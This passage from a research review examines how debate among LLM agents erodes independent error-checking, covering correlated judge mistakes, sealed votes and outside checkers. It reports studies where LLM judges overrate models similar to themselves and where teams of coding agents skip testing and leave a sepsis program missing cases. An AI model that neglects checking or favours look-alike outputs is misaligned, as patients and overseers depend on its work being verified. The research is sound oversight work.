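Fast agreement and poor quality therefore occurred together, but the speed may not have caused the poor quality. Temperature also affects agents that never meet, because when J is 0 the equation becomes m = tanh(βh), and lowering the temperature still makes copies with the same lean agree more often. A low temperature could thus produce fast agreement and repeat a shared bias without any contact. Returns are also a noisy measure of quality, since they depend on how American shares happened to perform in the period tested.

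Some of Okawa's own estimates raise doubts about conformity as the explanation. In a task on gender bias, the fitted strength of conformity was negative for the GPT models, meaning their agents tended to move away from the majority. With a negative value, the equation can't turn a small lean into a large one. Llama and DeepSeek models had positive values, so the theory fits them better.

A fairer test of speed would keep the temperature fixed and vary how soon agents read one another's answers. It would also need a control at the same temperature in which agents answer again without reading anyone else's.

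### Where debate has helped

Debate has improved accuracy most clearly on questions that agents often get wrong at first, as the break-even formula would suggest. In Nilayam and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% on competition mathematics for groups of three GPT-4.1 agents, and from 68.6% to 74.1% on graduate-level science for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On grade-school mathematics, where GPT-4.1 was already above 90%, accuracy barely changed.

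GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on competition mathematics, 6.7 of them from the first exchange. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that a majority vote produces this kind of gain, so agents may have moved towards an answer that two of the three had already found independently. A vote on the first answers might have produced some of the same gain.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to give the right answer an advantage in two ways. The first was to draw ten answers and start the debate with five that included as many different answers as possible, instead of taking five at random. This raised the share of debates in which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

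Zhu and colleagues also had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer. Models tend to be overconfident, so they trained the agents with rewards for being right and for matching their confidence to their accuracy. The training was also meant to teach agents to take their peers' confidence into account.

In theory, weighting answers by confidence removes the balance in Choi and colleagues' model. Suppose that three of five agents are right, and that confidence gives each right answer 1.5 times the weight of a wrong one. Adding the weighted answers, 4.5 right and 2 wrong, to the starting counts of 3 and 2 gives 7.5 and 4, so belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 65%. Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average whenever more confident answers are more likely to be right.

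The table compares the combined method with a vote and with ordinary debate, each using five agents.

| Questions | Qwen: vote | Debate | Combined method | Llama: vote | Debate | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 90.8% | 84.7% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Common sense | 80.8% | 72.7% | 82.8% | 71.8% | 68.8% | 75.2% |
| Sentence completion | 76.2% | 69.8% | 78.1% | 68.6% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
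| General knowledge | 76.4% | 72.7% | 76.9% | 71.1% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| Graduate-level science | 33.5% | 33.9% | 36.1% | 29.0% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| School science | 88.0% | 88.2% | 89.0% | 83.2% | 80.2% | 85.4% |

The combined method beat the vote every time, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. The comparison was unequal, because the method used models trained on the first four kinds of question and the vote used the original models. But the training didn't include the two science sets, and Llama's largest gain, 6.2 points, came on one of them. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the combined method also beat models trained to choose the best answer without the reward for accurate confidence.

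Varying the starting answers alone, which requires no training, beat ordinary debate in 11 of 12 comparisons and the vote in eight. In ordinary debates, however, the variety of the first answers explained less than 1% of the differences in how much debate improved the answers (correlations of 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama). Variety can help only if agents then recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

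### Whether early agreement is right

If fast agreement spreads errors, groups that agree in the first round or two should be wrong more often than groups that take longer to agree on equally hard questions. The closest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who counted how many of the seven judges in each group were right after each round. On one set of difficult comparisons, that number varied widely across groups after the first round. By the second round, the judges in most groups were either all right or all wrong.

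Most of the final result was therefore in place very early. The procedure also ends a debate as soon as all seven agree, which makes a unanimous mistake permanent. Hu and colleagues show that stopping once the overall pattern has settled, after two to eight rounds, lowers accuracy by at most about one point compared with allowing ten. They don't report accuracy separately by the round in which a group agreed.

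Such a breakdown could easily mislead, because groups agree sooner on easy questions. Suppose five independent agents are each right 90% of the time on half the questions, and each guess between two answers on the other half. Groups that are unanimous before contact will be right 95% of the time, because most of them were answering easy questions. Early agreement would look reliable even if contact made every later answer worse.

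To test how early agreement relates to accuracy, a researcher would need to run the same question many times and check whether the runs that agreed sooner were right more or less often than the others. But a run might agree early because more of its agents happened to start with the same answer, so the researcher would have to compare runs with the same number of right first answers.

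## How much error-checking a group loses when its members stop being independent

Fast agreement doesn't by itself make a group less accurate. Under DeGroot averaging with equal influence, the consensus is the mean of the initial answers, however many rounds it takes to reach. But as the answers converge, the group loses the spread that would have signalled doubt and the chance that a later check will catch an error that an earlier one missed.

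### What averaging keeps

In Golub and Jackson (2007), *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, each agent starts with the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. If every error has variance σ² and sᵢ is agent i's influence on the consensus, the error variance of the consensus is

σ²(s₁² + s₂² + ··· + sₙ²).

Suppose ten agents make independent errors, each with variance σ², and the group's answer is an average weighted by each agent's influence. If all ten have equal influence, the variance of the group's error is σ²/10. If one agent has half the influence and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is about 0.28σ², so the group is only as accurate as about 3.6 independent agents with equal influence.

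The sum of the squared influences lies between the square of the largest influence and the largest influence itself. This is why Wolitzky's condition for a growing group to approach the truth depends only on how much influence its most influential member has.

Golub and Jackson use four simple groups to show that speed and accuracy are unrelated. The table works them out for ten agents.

| Where each agent puts its weight | Halving time | Error variance of the consensus |
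|---|---|---|
| Equally on all ten | full agreement in one round | 0.1σ² |
| All on agent 1 | full agreement in one round | σ² |
| 90% on itself, the rest equally on the other nine | 5.9 rounds | 0.1σ² |
| 90% on itself, the rest on agent 1 | 6.6 rounds | σ² |

The result depends on agents averaging repeatedly. In Dasaratha and He (2017), *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, agents instead speak once each, in turn, and faster agreement does make errors more likely. Each agent treats every earlier answer as fresh evidence, ignoring that the earlier speakers had listened to one another. If everyone hears all the earlier speakers, the fifth answer gives the five agents' private evidence weights of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, in speaking order. That answer is about as accurate as three independent pieces of evidence, and no later answer does better.

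Dasaratha and He tested the idea on people, in 260 groups of 40. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing any given earlier guess in half the groups (the sparse ones) and a 75% chance in the rest (the dense ones). The last eight people in the sparse groups were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no guesses, compared with 5.7% in the dense groups. A debate in which agents speak in turn may resemble this experiment more than DeGroot averaging.

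Even when averaging loses no accuracy, it hides how accurate the estimate is likely to be. Suppose five agents estimate that a repair will take 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 hours, and another five estimate 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62. Both means are 60, but the standard error calculated from the spread is 7.1 hours in the first group and 0.7 in the second. After one round of equal averaging within each group, all ten agents answer 60, and only someone who kept the first answers can tell which group's estimate to trust more.

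### The arithmetic of checking

Checking differs from estimating because one objection can be enough to stop a mistake. Suppose five checkers each catch a fault with probability 0.7. Five independent checkers all miss it 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵), while five copies that always give the same verdict miss it 30% of the time. Independence matters much less under a majority vote, which is correct 83.7% of the time with independent checkers and 70% of the time with copies.

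If any single objection stops the work, independent checkers raise more false alarms than copies of one checker do. When each checker objects to 10% of sound programs, five independent checkers raise a false alarm on 41% of them, compared with 10% for five copies.

Most groups fall somewhere between independence and copying. If n errors have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to the variance for a group of fully independent checkers gives the effective number of checkers:

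n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five checkers whose errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent checkers. Adding more checkers with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Unequal influence also matters less when errors are correlated. With ρ = 0.5, the ten agents' consensus has error variance 0.55σ² if they have equal influence and 0.64σ² if one agent has half the influence.

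The formula describes the accuracy of an average and assumes all pairs are equally correlated. It doesn't determine how often every checker misses the same fault. In every row of the table, each checker catches 70% of faults. The middle three rows also have the same error correlation, 0.5, and so the same effective number.

| How the five checkers' misses coincide | All five miss a fault | A majority catches it |
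|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 0.24% | 83.7% |
| Half the time, all five repeat one checker's verdict | 15.1% | 76.8% |
| Nobody can see 18% of faults, and each checker misses 15% of the rest | 17.7% | 80.2% |
| Everybody sees 54% of faults, and each checker misses 65% of the rest | 5.4% | 64.7% |
| Always | 30% | 70% |

Whether a correlation of 0.5 is harmful therefore depends on what causes it and on how the group combines its verdicts. When some faults are obvious and the rest are hard, all five checkers rarely miss the same fault, but a majority vote does worse than a single checker. When some faults are invisible to everyone, a majority vote does well, but far more faults get past all five. Measuring how often a group misses a fault altogether requires counting those cases directly.

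### Mistakes that models share before they meet

Even models that have never read one another's answers make many of the same mistakes. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average error correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. About half of these shared mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction".

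Larger panels aren't much better. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt counted as only about 2.6 independent votes. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, five judges count as 1.6 independent votes if they all come from one family and 2.1 if each comes from a different family. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.49 among 13 judges on two datasets, so no number of similar judges would count as more than about two independent votes.

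In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to calculate how often two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
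| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Replacing a weak checker with a strong one may therefore make a panel more accurate but less independent.

Random guessing is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong options more often than chance. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often two models fail on the same question or give a value of ρ for the formula.

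Kim and colleagues also showed how shared mistakes weaken checking. They used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. When the judge and another model made the same mistake, the judge counted the wrong answer as right. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially those from the same company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure of similarity is

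(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 65.3% of questions. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. (The full version uses the probabilities that models assign to each option instead of only their chosen answers.)

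Goel and colleagues had nine LLM judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being marked. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right against 41%.

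Across 130 models, more accurate models from different developers were more similar to each other. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. But these comparisons are correlational, and nobody made a model less similar to a judge while keeping its ability the same.

#### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model got wrong. If these are a share β of all questions, a vote can be right at most 1 − β of the time, because it can only choose an answer that some model gave. Chen proves that for three or more models, pairwise correlations don't determine β. In the table of five checkers, for example, β ranges from 5.4% to 17.7% at the same correlation.

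| Questions | Models | All wrong | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to 3% |
| Graduate-level science, written answers | not stated | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

The 67 models came from 21 providers and included some of the strongest available in June 2026. A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail together on 2.1% of the mathematics questions, less than half the actual figure. The underestimate was negligible for pairs of models and grew with the size of the panel. An estimate based on pairwise correlation is therefore most likely to be too low for large panels, where people might expect the most protection against errors.

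All of these rates are based on a small number of questions. Some of the 17 mathematics questions may also have a wrong answer in the key, which would make 67 good models appear to fail together. The zero for multiple choice is little evidence of independence, because if 52 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would almost certainly be right.

The change between the two science tests is harder to dismiss, because Chen asked the same 79 questions in both. At least one model got each question right when the questions came with answer options, but all the models failed on ten of them when the options were removed. Most checking of programs and arguments is more like the version without options, because the checker has no short list of possible faults.

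Different models still have some value as checkers. Chen compared votes by three models of similar accuracy with votes by three answers from the best model. The error correlation was 0.42 for the mixed group and 0.80 for the single model. By the formula, the mixed group is worth 1.6 independent checkers and the single model's three answers are worth 1.2. On average, the mixed group was 2.7 percentage points more accurate. When Chen combined models without matching their accuracy, the vote was usually worse than the best member alone, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

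### What discussion adds

Only an increase in error correlation above the level that existed before the models interacted can be attributed to discussion. The best comparison comes from the effective numbers that Batra and colleagues estimated for groups of three. These estimates imply an error correlation of 0.21 to 0.38 after agents reconsidered alone and 0.90 to 0.97 after they debated.

The test used only questions on which the agents initially disagreed, which excludes most of the mistakes all three shared from the start. The correlation before debate would probably be higher on a full set of questions. The comparison between debating and reconsidering alone is still fair because both used the same questions.

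Answers can become highly correlated during discussion without the group losing information. Under pure averaging, all final answers are identical, so their errors are perfectly correlated, yet the consensus is as accurate as the mean of the initial answers. An effective number of 1.02 means that once you have one final answer, the second and third add almost nothing. That one answer could still be much better than one from an agent that hadn't seen the others' answers. In Batra and colleagues' debates, however, the final majority was only slightly more accurate than the majority before discussion, if at all, while the agents became unanimously wrong more often.

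The next table combines the two stages for five checkers who each catch 70% of faults. The correlation before contact comes from the nine-judge panel, and the correlation after contact is the middle of Batra and colleagues' range. The calculation assumes that errors coincide because all five sometimes repeat one checker's verdict.

| | Error correlation | Effective number | All five miss a fault |
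|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 5 | 0.24% |
| Different models before contact | 0.39 | 1.95 | 11.8% |
| After a long debate | 0.94 | 1.05 | 28.2% |

These numbers come from different tasks, so they are only an illustration. They suggest that five agents are equivalent to about two independent checkers before any discussion, and that debate then removes most of the second checker's contribution. Although most of the loss in independent checkers occurs before the debate, more than half of the rise in the miss rate comes from the debate, because going from two checkers to one raises the miss rate more than going from five to four.

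Making the agents' first answers more varied doesn't necessarily keep them from converging. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their debates at a higher temperature, so that copies of Qwen2.5-7B disagreed more at the start. By the third round, 87.2% of the agents gave the most common answer on the knowledge questions, compared with 90.1% at the lower temperature. Accuracy rose by one percentage point or less on both sets of questions.

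### Leaving the checking to someone else

A group can also lose checks without any member changing its opinion, if members assume somebody else will do the checking. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Suppose five checkers are fully independent and would each catch a fault 70% of the time, but each looks only half the time. Together they miss 11.6% of faults, about as many as the different models in the previous table. If each looks less than about 31% of the time, the five together miss more faults than one checker who always looks.

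*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents in teams check less than agents working alone. In the main task, agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of sepsis cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets, because treating enough patients to catch 95% of cases would cost more than $1,400 on average. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

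In each run, either one agent wrote the whole program or a manager divided it among eight coders. All agents in a team used the same model, and the researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. The coders shared files but could not message one another, so pressure to agree with peers probably does not explain any difference.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

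Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than single agents to do each of these. Averaged over the five models, at least one agent noticed the harm in only 27% of ordinary team runs, even though each team had nine members.

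Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing. They conclude that reduced checking accounts for most of the gap. This conclusion is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers randomly assigned runs to single agents or teams but only observed the checking. If a program works well from the start, the agents have no harm to notice or fix, so the program's quality partly determines what the transcripts can contain.

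#### What restored the checks

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. In one, the manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and free to edit any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the ordinary team's safety score.

| Model | Group chat | Safety lead | Specification | Lead and specification | Single agent |
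|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.2 | 78.9 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 59.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 15.9 | 23.1 | 15.8 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | −2.8 | 37.6 | 7.3 | 36.1 | 34.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 19.1 | 0.9 |
| Opus 4.1 | 6.3 | −0.6 | 10.5 | 10.9 | 4.7 |

The lead and the specification worked best together. Having coders review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either, and worked less well than giving one agent that responsibility.

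The specification seems to work differently from the lead. It barely changed how often teams tested the program or noticed harm, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. A higher safety score here is not always evidence of better checking, because caution alone can raise it. For example, a program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis.

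The group chat raised Mythos Preview's score by 54 points, and its teams went back to testing and fixing the program much as single agents do. More contact among agents restored checks here but made them redundant in Batra and colleagues' debates. Agents in a debate all work on the same question, so reading a peer's answer can replace an independent attempt. The coding agents each worked on a different part of the program, so without the chat they had fewer ways to learn about problems elsewhere in it.

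The results were weaker on a second programming task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation. Teams scored between 3 and 17 points lower than single agents, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap rather than the largest. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing explained only about 16% of the gap, and even that share could be due to chance. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead more than made up the difference.

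## Delaying, thinning or interrupting contact to keep checks independent

When one member of a group finds a good answer, contact lets the others adopt it, but it can also lead them to stop working on other answers, one of which might have turned out better. Researchers studied this trade-off in human groups long before LLMs, and one experiment varied the timing of contact.

### Scientists who hear less from one another

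Zollman (2007) simulated scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those their colleagues share with them. If the better method happens to give poor results early on and everyone sees them, all the scientists may drop it, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. With less sharing, some scientists never see the poor results and keep using the better method. Under some conditions, less connected communities therefore settled on the right method more often, though they took longer. DeGroot averaging can't reproduce this effect, because its agents collect no evidence after forming their first opinions.

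In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman describes two ways to prolong disagreement among scientists: limiting what they hear and giving them extreme starting beliefs. Using both keeps the disagreement going too long, and the community does worse than with either alone. A debate that combines sparse links between agents with prompts telling them to resist changing their minds might have the same problem.

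*In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) replies that the benefit of sharing less appears only in a narrow range of the model's settings, where learning is hard because there are few scientists, small experiments and little difference between the methods. Elsewhere, sharing everything is about as reliable, and it is faster. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* adds that a community also loses something when it is slow to agree on a theory that works.

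*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that, like sparse links, noisy communication and people's reluctance to change delay agreement, because they keep more solutions under consideration while the group moves towards consensus.

### Whether slower networks find better answers

Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated agents searching for good solutions to a complex problem, and found that agents who could see only their near neighbours did better in the long run than a fully connected group. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports the opposite result in people. In 256 online experiments with groups of 16, networks that spread information quickly did better, even on the kind of problem expected to favour slow ones.

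*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) found in simulations that fast networks performed better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts, while slow networks performed better when agents copied the best one. The type of problem also matters. *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* found that tight local cliques helped people on problems that reward broad exploration, while long-range links helped on problems that need less of it. In a data science competition reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, slow networks beat fast ones in every trial.

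*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models groups whose members can either copy a better solution or combine their skills to improve one. Groups that only copied often did worse than people working alone. Sparse networks worked best when members mostly copied, and dense networks when they mostly collaborated.

This distinction may explain why more contact helped Srinivasan and colleagues' programming teams, whose members could collaborate, but did not help in most debates, where an agent can copy a peer's verdict.

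### Whether influence spoils a group's estimate

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students estimate figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, answered each question five times and earned money for being close. Between answers, they saw everyone's estimates, only the average, or nothing, depending on the question.

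Seeing other people's estimates greatly narrowed the spread of guesses but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's average, which the researchers calculated using logarithms because a few guesses were far too high. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and people who had seen others' estimates became more confident than those who hadn't.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use shows what convergence can and can't improve:

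squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

If the repair takes 65 hours, the five agents' estimates of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 hours have an average squared error of 225 and a variance of 200. The difference, 25, is the squared error of the group's mean. If every agent then moves to the mean of 60, the variance falls to 0 and the average squared error falls to 25. The agents are now much more accurate on average, but the group's mean is no more accurate than before because it is still 60.

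*The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) argues that Lorenz and colleagues had too little data to detect an improvement in the average. Becker's larger experiment, first published in 2017 with Brackbill and Centola, found that when everyone had the same number of contacts, group estimates became more accurate after people saw one another's answers. In networks with one highly influential person, estimates were as likely to get worse as better.

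Becker's explanation fits within DeGroot averaging. If every agent reads all the others and agent i gives its own estimate a share aᵢ of the weight, its influence is proportional to 1/(1 − aᵢ). Suppose the agents at 60 and 70 hours, who are closest to the truth, give their own estimates 80% of the weight, while the others give theirs 60%. Those two then have twice the influence of the others, and the consensus is 61.4 hours instead of 60.

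An LLM group can gain in this way only if its more accurate agents are less likely to change their answers. In the debates Bertalanič and Fortuna studied, that was true of Qwen agents on mathematics but not of Llama agents on knowledge questions.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of a centralised network depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so a designer can't tell from the network alone whether contact will help.

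### Contact every third round

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) gave groups of three people a map of 25 cities and asked each person to find the shortest route through all of them. Everyone had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds. In the constant-contact groups, people saw their partners' latest routes in every round after the first. In the intermittent groups, people saw their partners' routes only in rounds 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16. Members of the remaining groups had no contact with each other.

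| | Constant contact | Intermittent contact | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that found the shortest route | 33.3% | 48.3% | 44.1% |
| Different routes tried per group | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.5 |
| Turns that began close to the shortest route | 18.5% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Those turns in which the person improved | 2.9% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups in constant contact. They also found it more often than groups with no contact, but that difference could be chance. Their average route was clearly better than that of groups with no contact and about as good as that of groups in constant contact. Breaks therefore preserved most of the variety that people produce alone without losing the benefit of learning from others.

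The last two rows help explain the result. Constant contact brought more people close to the shortest route, but they then rarely improved. Multiplying the two rows gives the share of all turns in which someone close to the shortest route got closer: 0.5% with constant contact, 0.9% with intermittent contact and 0.6% with none.

The largest improvements came when contact resumed after a break, even for the person who already had the group's best route. A worse route can contain a correct stretch that the best one lacks. After two rounds apart, the partners' routes contained more such stretches than under constant contact.

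Bernstein and colleagues changed the number of exchanges as well as their timing. Constant-contact groups had 16 exchanges and intermittent groups had five, so the experiment doesn't show whether five in a row would have worked equally well. People also saw the length of every route, so they could tell at once whether a partner's was better. Agents judging whether a program works have no such score. Bare verdicts also can't be usefully combined, so checkers who hope to benefit in the same way should probably exchange lists of suspected faults.

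#### Saved solutions

In a second set of trials, people could also see their own best route so far and reload it with one click. They tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and their average route improved. But intermittent contact no longer had an advantage. The shortest route was found by 39.1% of groups in constant contact, 39.3% of groups in intermittent contact and 38.1% of groups with no contact.

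Most LLM agents in debates work under something like the second condition, because their earlier answers stay in the prompt and tend to anchor them. Adding silent rounds may therefore achieve little. Under DeGroot averaging, silent rounds only delay convergence, because an agent that reads no other agent's answers keeps the same opinion. A better LLM version of the experiment would remove earlier answers from the prompt during the solo rounds and have each agent start afresh.

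### Sealing first answers and voting on them

A designer can have every agent answer before it reads any other agent's answer, and store these first answers unchanged. Many debates already collect first answers but count only the final ones, so storing them adds almost no work. When agents speak in turn, this method requires one extra answer from each agent after the first.

The table shows what a group could gain by acting on sealed verdicts. In this example, five checkers examine 1,000 programs, 100 of which are faulty. Each checker catches 70% of faults and objects to 10% of sound programs. For both misses and false alarms, the calculation uses the earlier illustrative error correlations of 0.39 before contact and 0.94 after a long debate. It also assumes that discussion doesn't change the accuracy of individual checkers.

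| Verdicts used | Rule for rejecting a program | Faulty programs caught, of 100 | Sound programs rejected, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Any objection | 88 | 260 |
| Sealed | Majority objects | 78 | 40 |
| After debate | Any objection | 72 | 107 |
| After debate | Majority objects | 71 | 85 |

The sealed majority vote catches more faults than either rule applied after debate, and it rejects fewer sound programs. Debate would match it only if it raised each checker's catch rate from 70% to about 78% and halved its false alarms. Acting on any sealed objection catches ten more faults than the sealed majority vote but raises 220 more false alarms, so it makes sense only if rechecking a program takes little effort.

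Choi and colleagues' experiments, in which a vote on the first answers beat debate, support the same conclusion. But the vote fails when most agents start out wrong, which is more likely on the hard questions where debate has sometimes helped. One compromise is to use the sealed vote by default and let discussion overturn it only if the agents produce evidence an outsider can check, such as an input that makes the program fail.

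Sealing may also lead an agent to defend the answer it committed to when the others disagree, whether that answer is right or wrong. Sealing also cannot remove errors that the agents shared before they answered.

### Sparse links and different models

With fewer links, an agent's error reaches fewer others in each round, and agents have less to read. This fits Fadel and colleagues' finding that groups kept more of their disagreement in a sparse ring than when every agent read all the others.

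Sparse links protect independence only temporarily. If agents repeatedly average their views with their neighbours', even a ring of eight loses about 95% of its slowest-fading disagreement in 14 rounds, so the group has to collect its verdicts early to benefit. Neighbours in a sparse group can also agree while the group as a whole doesn't, which can mislead an observer.

Using different models reduces the correlation between their errors before contact, but is far from eliminating it, and a weak model can outvote a strong one. The variety of verdicts also may not survive discussion, as happened with Shu's judges from seven providers. Different models are therefore most useful when they can't read one another's output, either as separate voters or as an outside checker.

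### Stopping without treating agreement as proof

Many debates stop as soon as all the agents agree. This saves money, but it means the agents don't go on to check the agreed answer for errors.

Hu and colleagues add a second stopping rule based on stability. After each round, they fit a statistical distribution to the number of judges who are right, across many questions. They stop once the largest gap between one round's cumulative curve and the next has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. This reduces the number of rounds with little loss of accuracy. But counting right judges requires questions with known answers, so a designer would have to set the number of rounds on a test set and then apply it to new questions. A group can also be stable when it is unanimously wrong.

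LASE, the leader-based debate that Yoa and colleagues designed, stops when the leader is confident. They prove that, under certain assumptions, consulting peers raises accuracy by at least

P(unsure) × ρ × δ.

Here ρ is the chance that a consulted peer offers sound reasoning when the leader is unsure, and δ is how much that reasoning raises the leader's chance of being right. With the leader unsure on 20% of problems, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.4, the gain is four percentage points. The proof assumes that consulting peers does no harm when none of them has sound reasoning. Peers don't check the mistakes the leader makes when it is confident.

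Sealed answers offer a way to decide how much an agreement is worth. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time and split three to two, the odds that the majority is right are 4 to 1. If the two dissenters later give way without offering new evidence, the odds are still 4 to 1. Had all five agreed under seal, the odds would have been 1,024 to 1. (Correlated errors would lower that second figure a great deal.)

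A stopping rule could therefore end the discussion at a fixed round, accept only answers on which the sealed verdicts agreed, and send the rest to an outside check. Shu's judges were unanimous at the start on only a quarter of the 600 solutions, so the other three quarters would need checking. Sending only close votes would require fewer checks but would let through more of the errors that most agents share.

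### A checker that never reads the discussion

An outside checker sees the request and the finished work but not the debate. Suppose the five checkers have debated at length and all miss 28.2% of faults, as in the earlier illustration, and a sixth checker catches 70%.

| Correlation between the sixth checker's misses and the group's | Faults that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| 0, fully independent | 8.5% |
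| 0.39, a different model that hasn't read the debate | 16.5% |
| 0.94, as close to the group as the debaters are to one another | 27.8% |

A sixth checker that reads the debate and comes to share the group's view adds almost nothing, however capable it is. One that doesn't read the debate removes about 40% of the remaining misses at the middle correlation. Even with its help, the group misses more errors than the 11.8% the original five would have missed with sealed verdicts.

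Keeping the checker outside the group is harder than it sounds. The finished work can reveal the group's opinion, for instance through a code comment stating that someone has already verified a function. A model that shares the group's blind spots isn't really outside either. Group members may also check less once they know that someone else will.

The checker still needs facts about the work. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' study had access to every file, but it was part of the team, so its success is better evidence for giving one agent responsibility for the whole system than for isolating the checker. It is reasonable to give an outside checker the files, data and test results, but withhold other agents' verdicts and arguments until it has recorded its own.

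### Tests and machine-checked proofs

Running a program is a check that doesn't depend on opinion, so a wrong result is still wrong even if five agents agree that the program works. Participants in Bernstein and colleagues' study had a similar check, because a computer measured every route. The measurements could show that one route was shorter than another, but not that a route was the shortest possible.

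Repeating a test on new random inputs adds more than asking another agent with the same blind spot. If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 random tests will all miss it 37% of the time, and 300 will all miss it 5% of the time. Each test is as informative as the last, whereas five checkers with an error correlation of 0.39 give about as much information as two independent ones. But random tests do badly on rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a million, 1,000 tests will find it only about 0.1% of the time.

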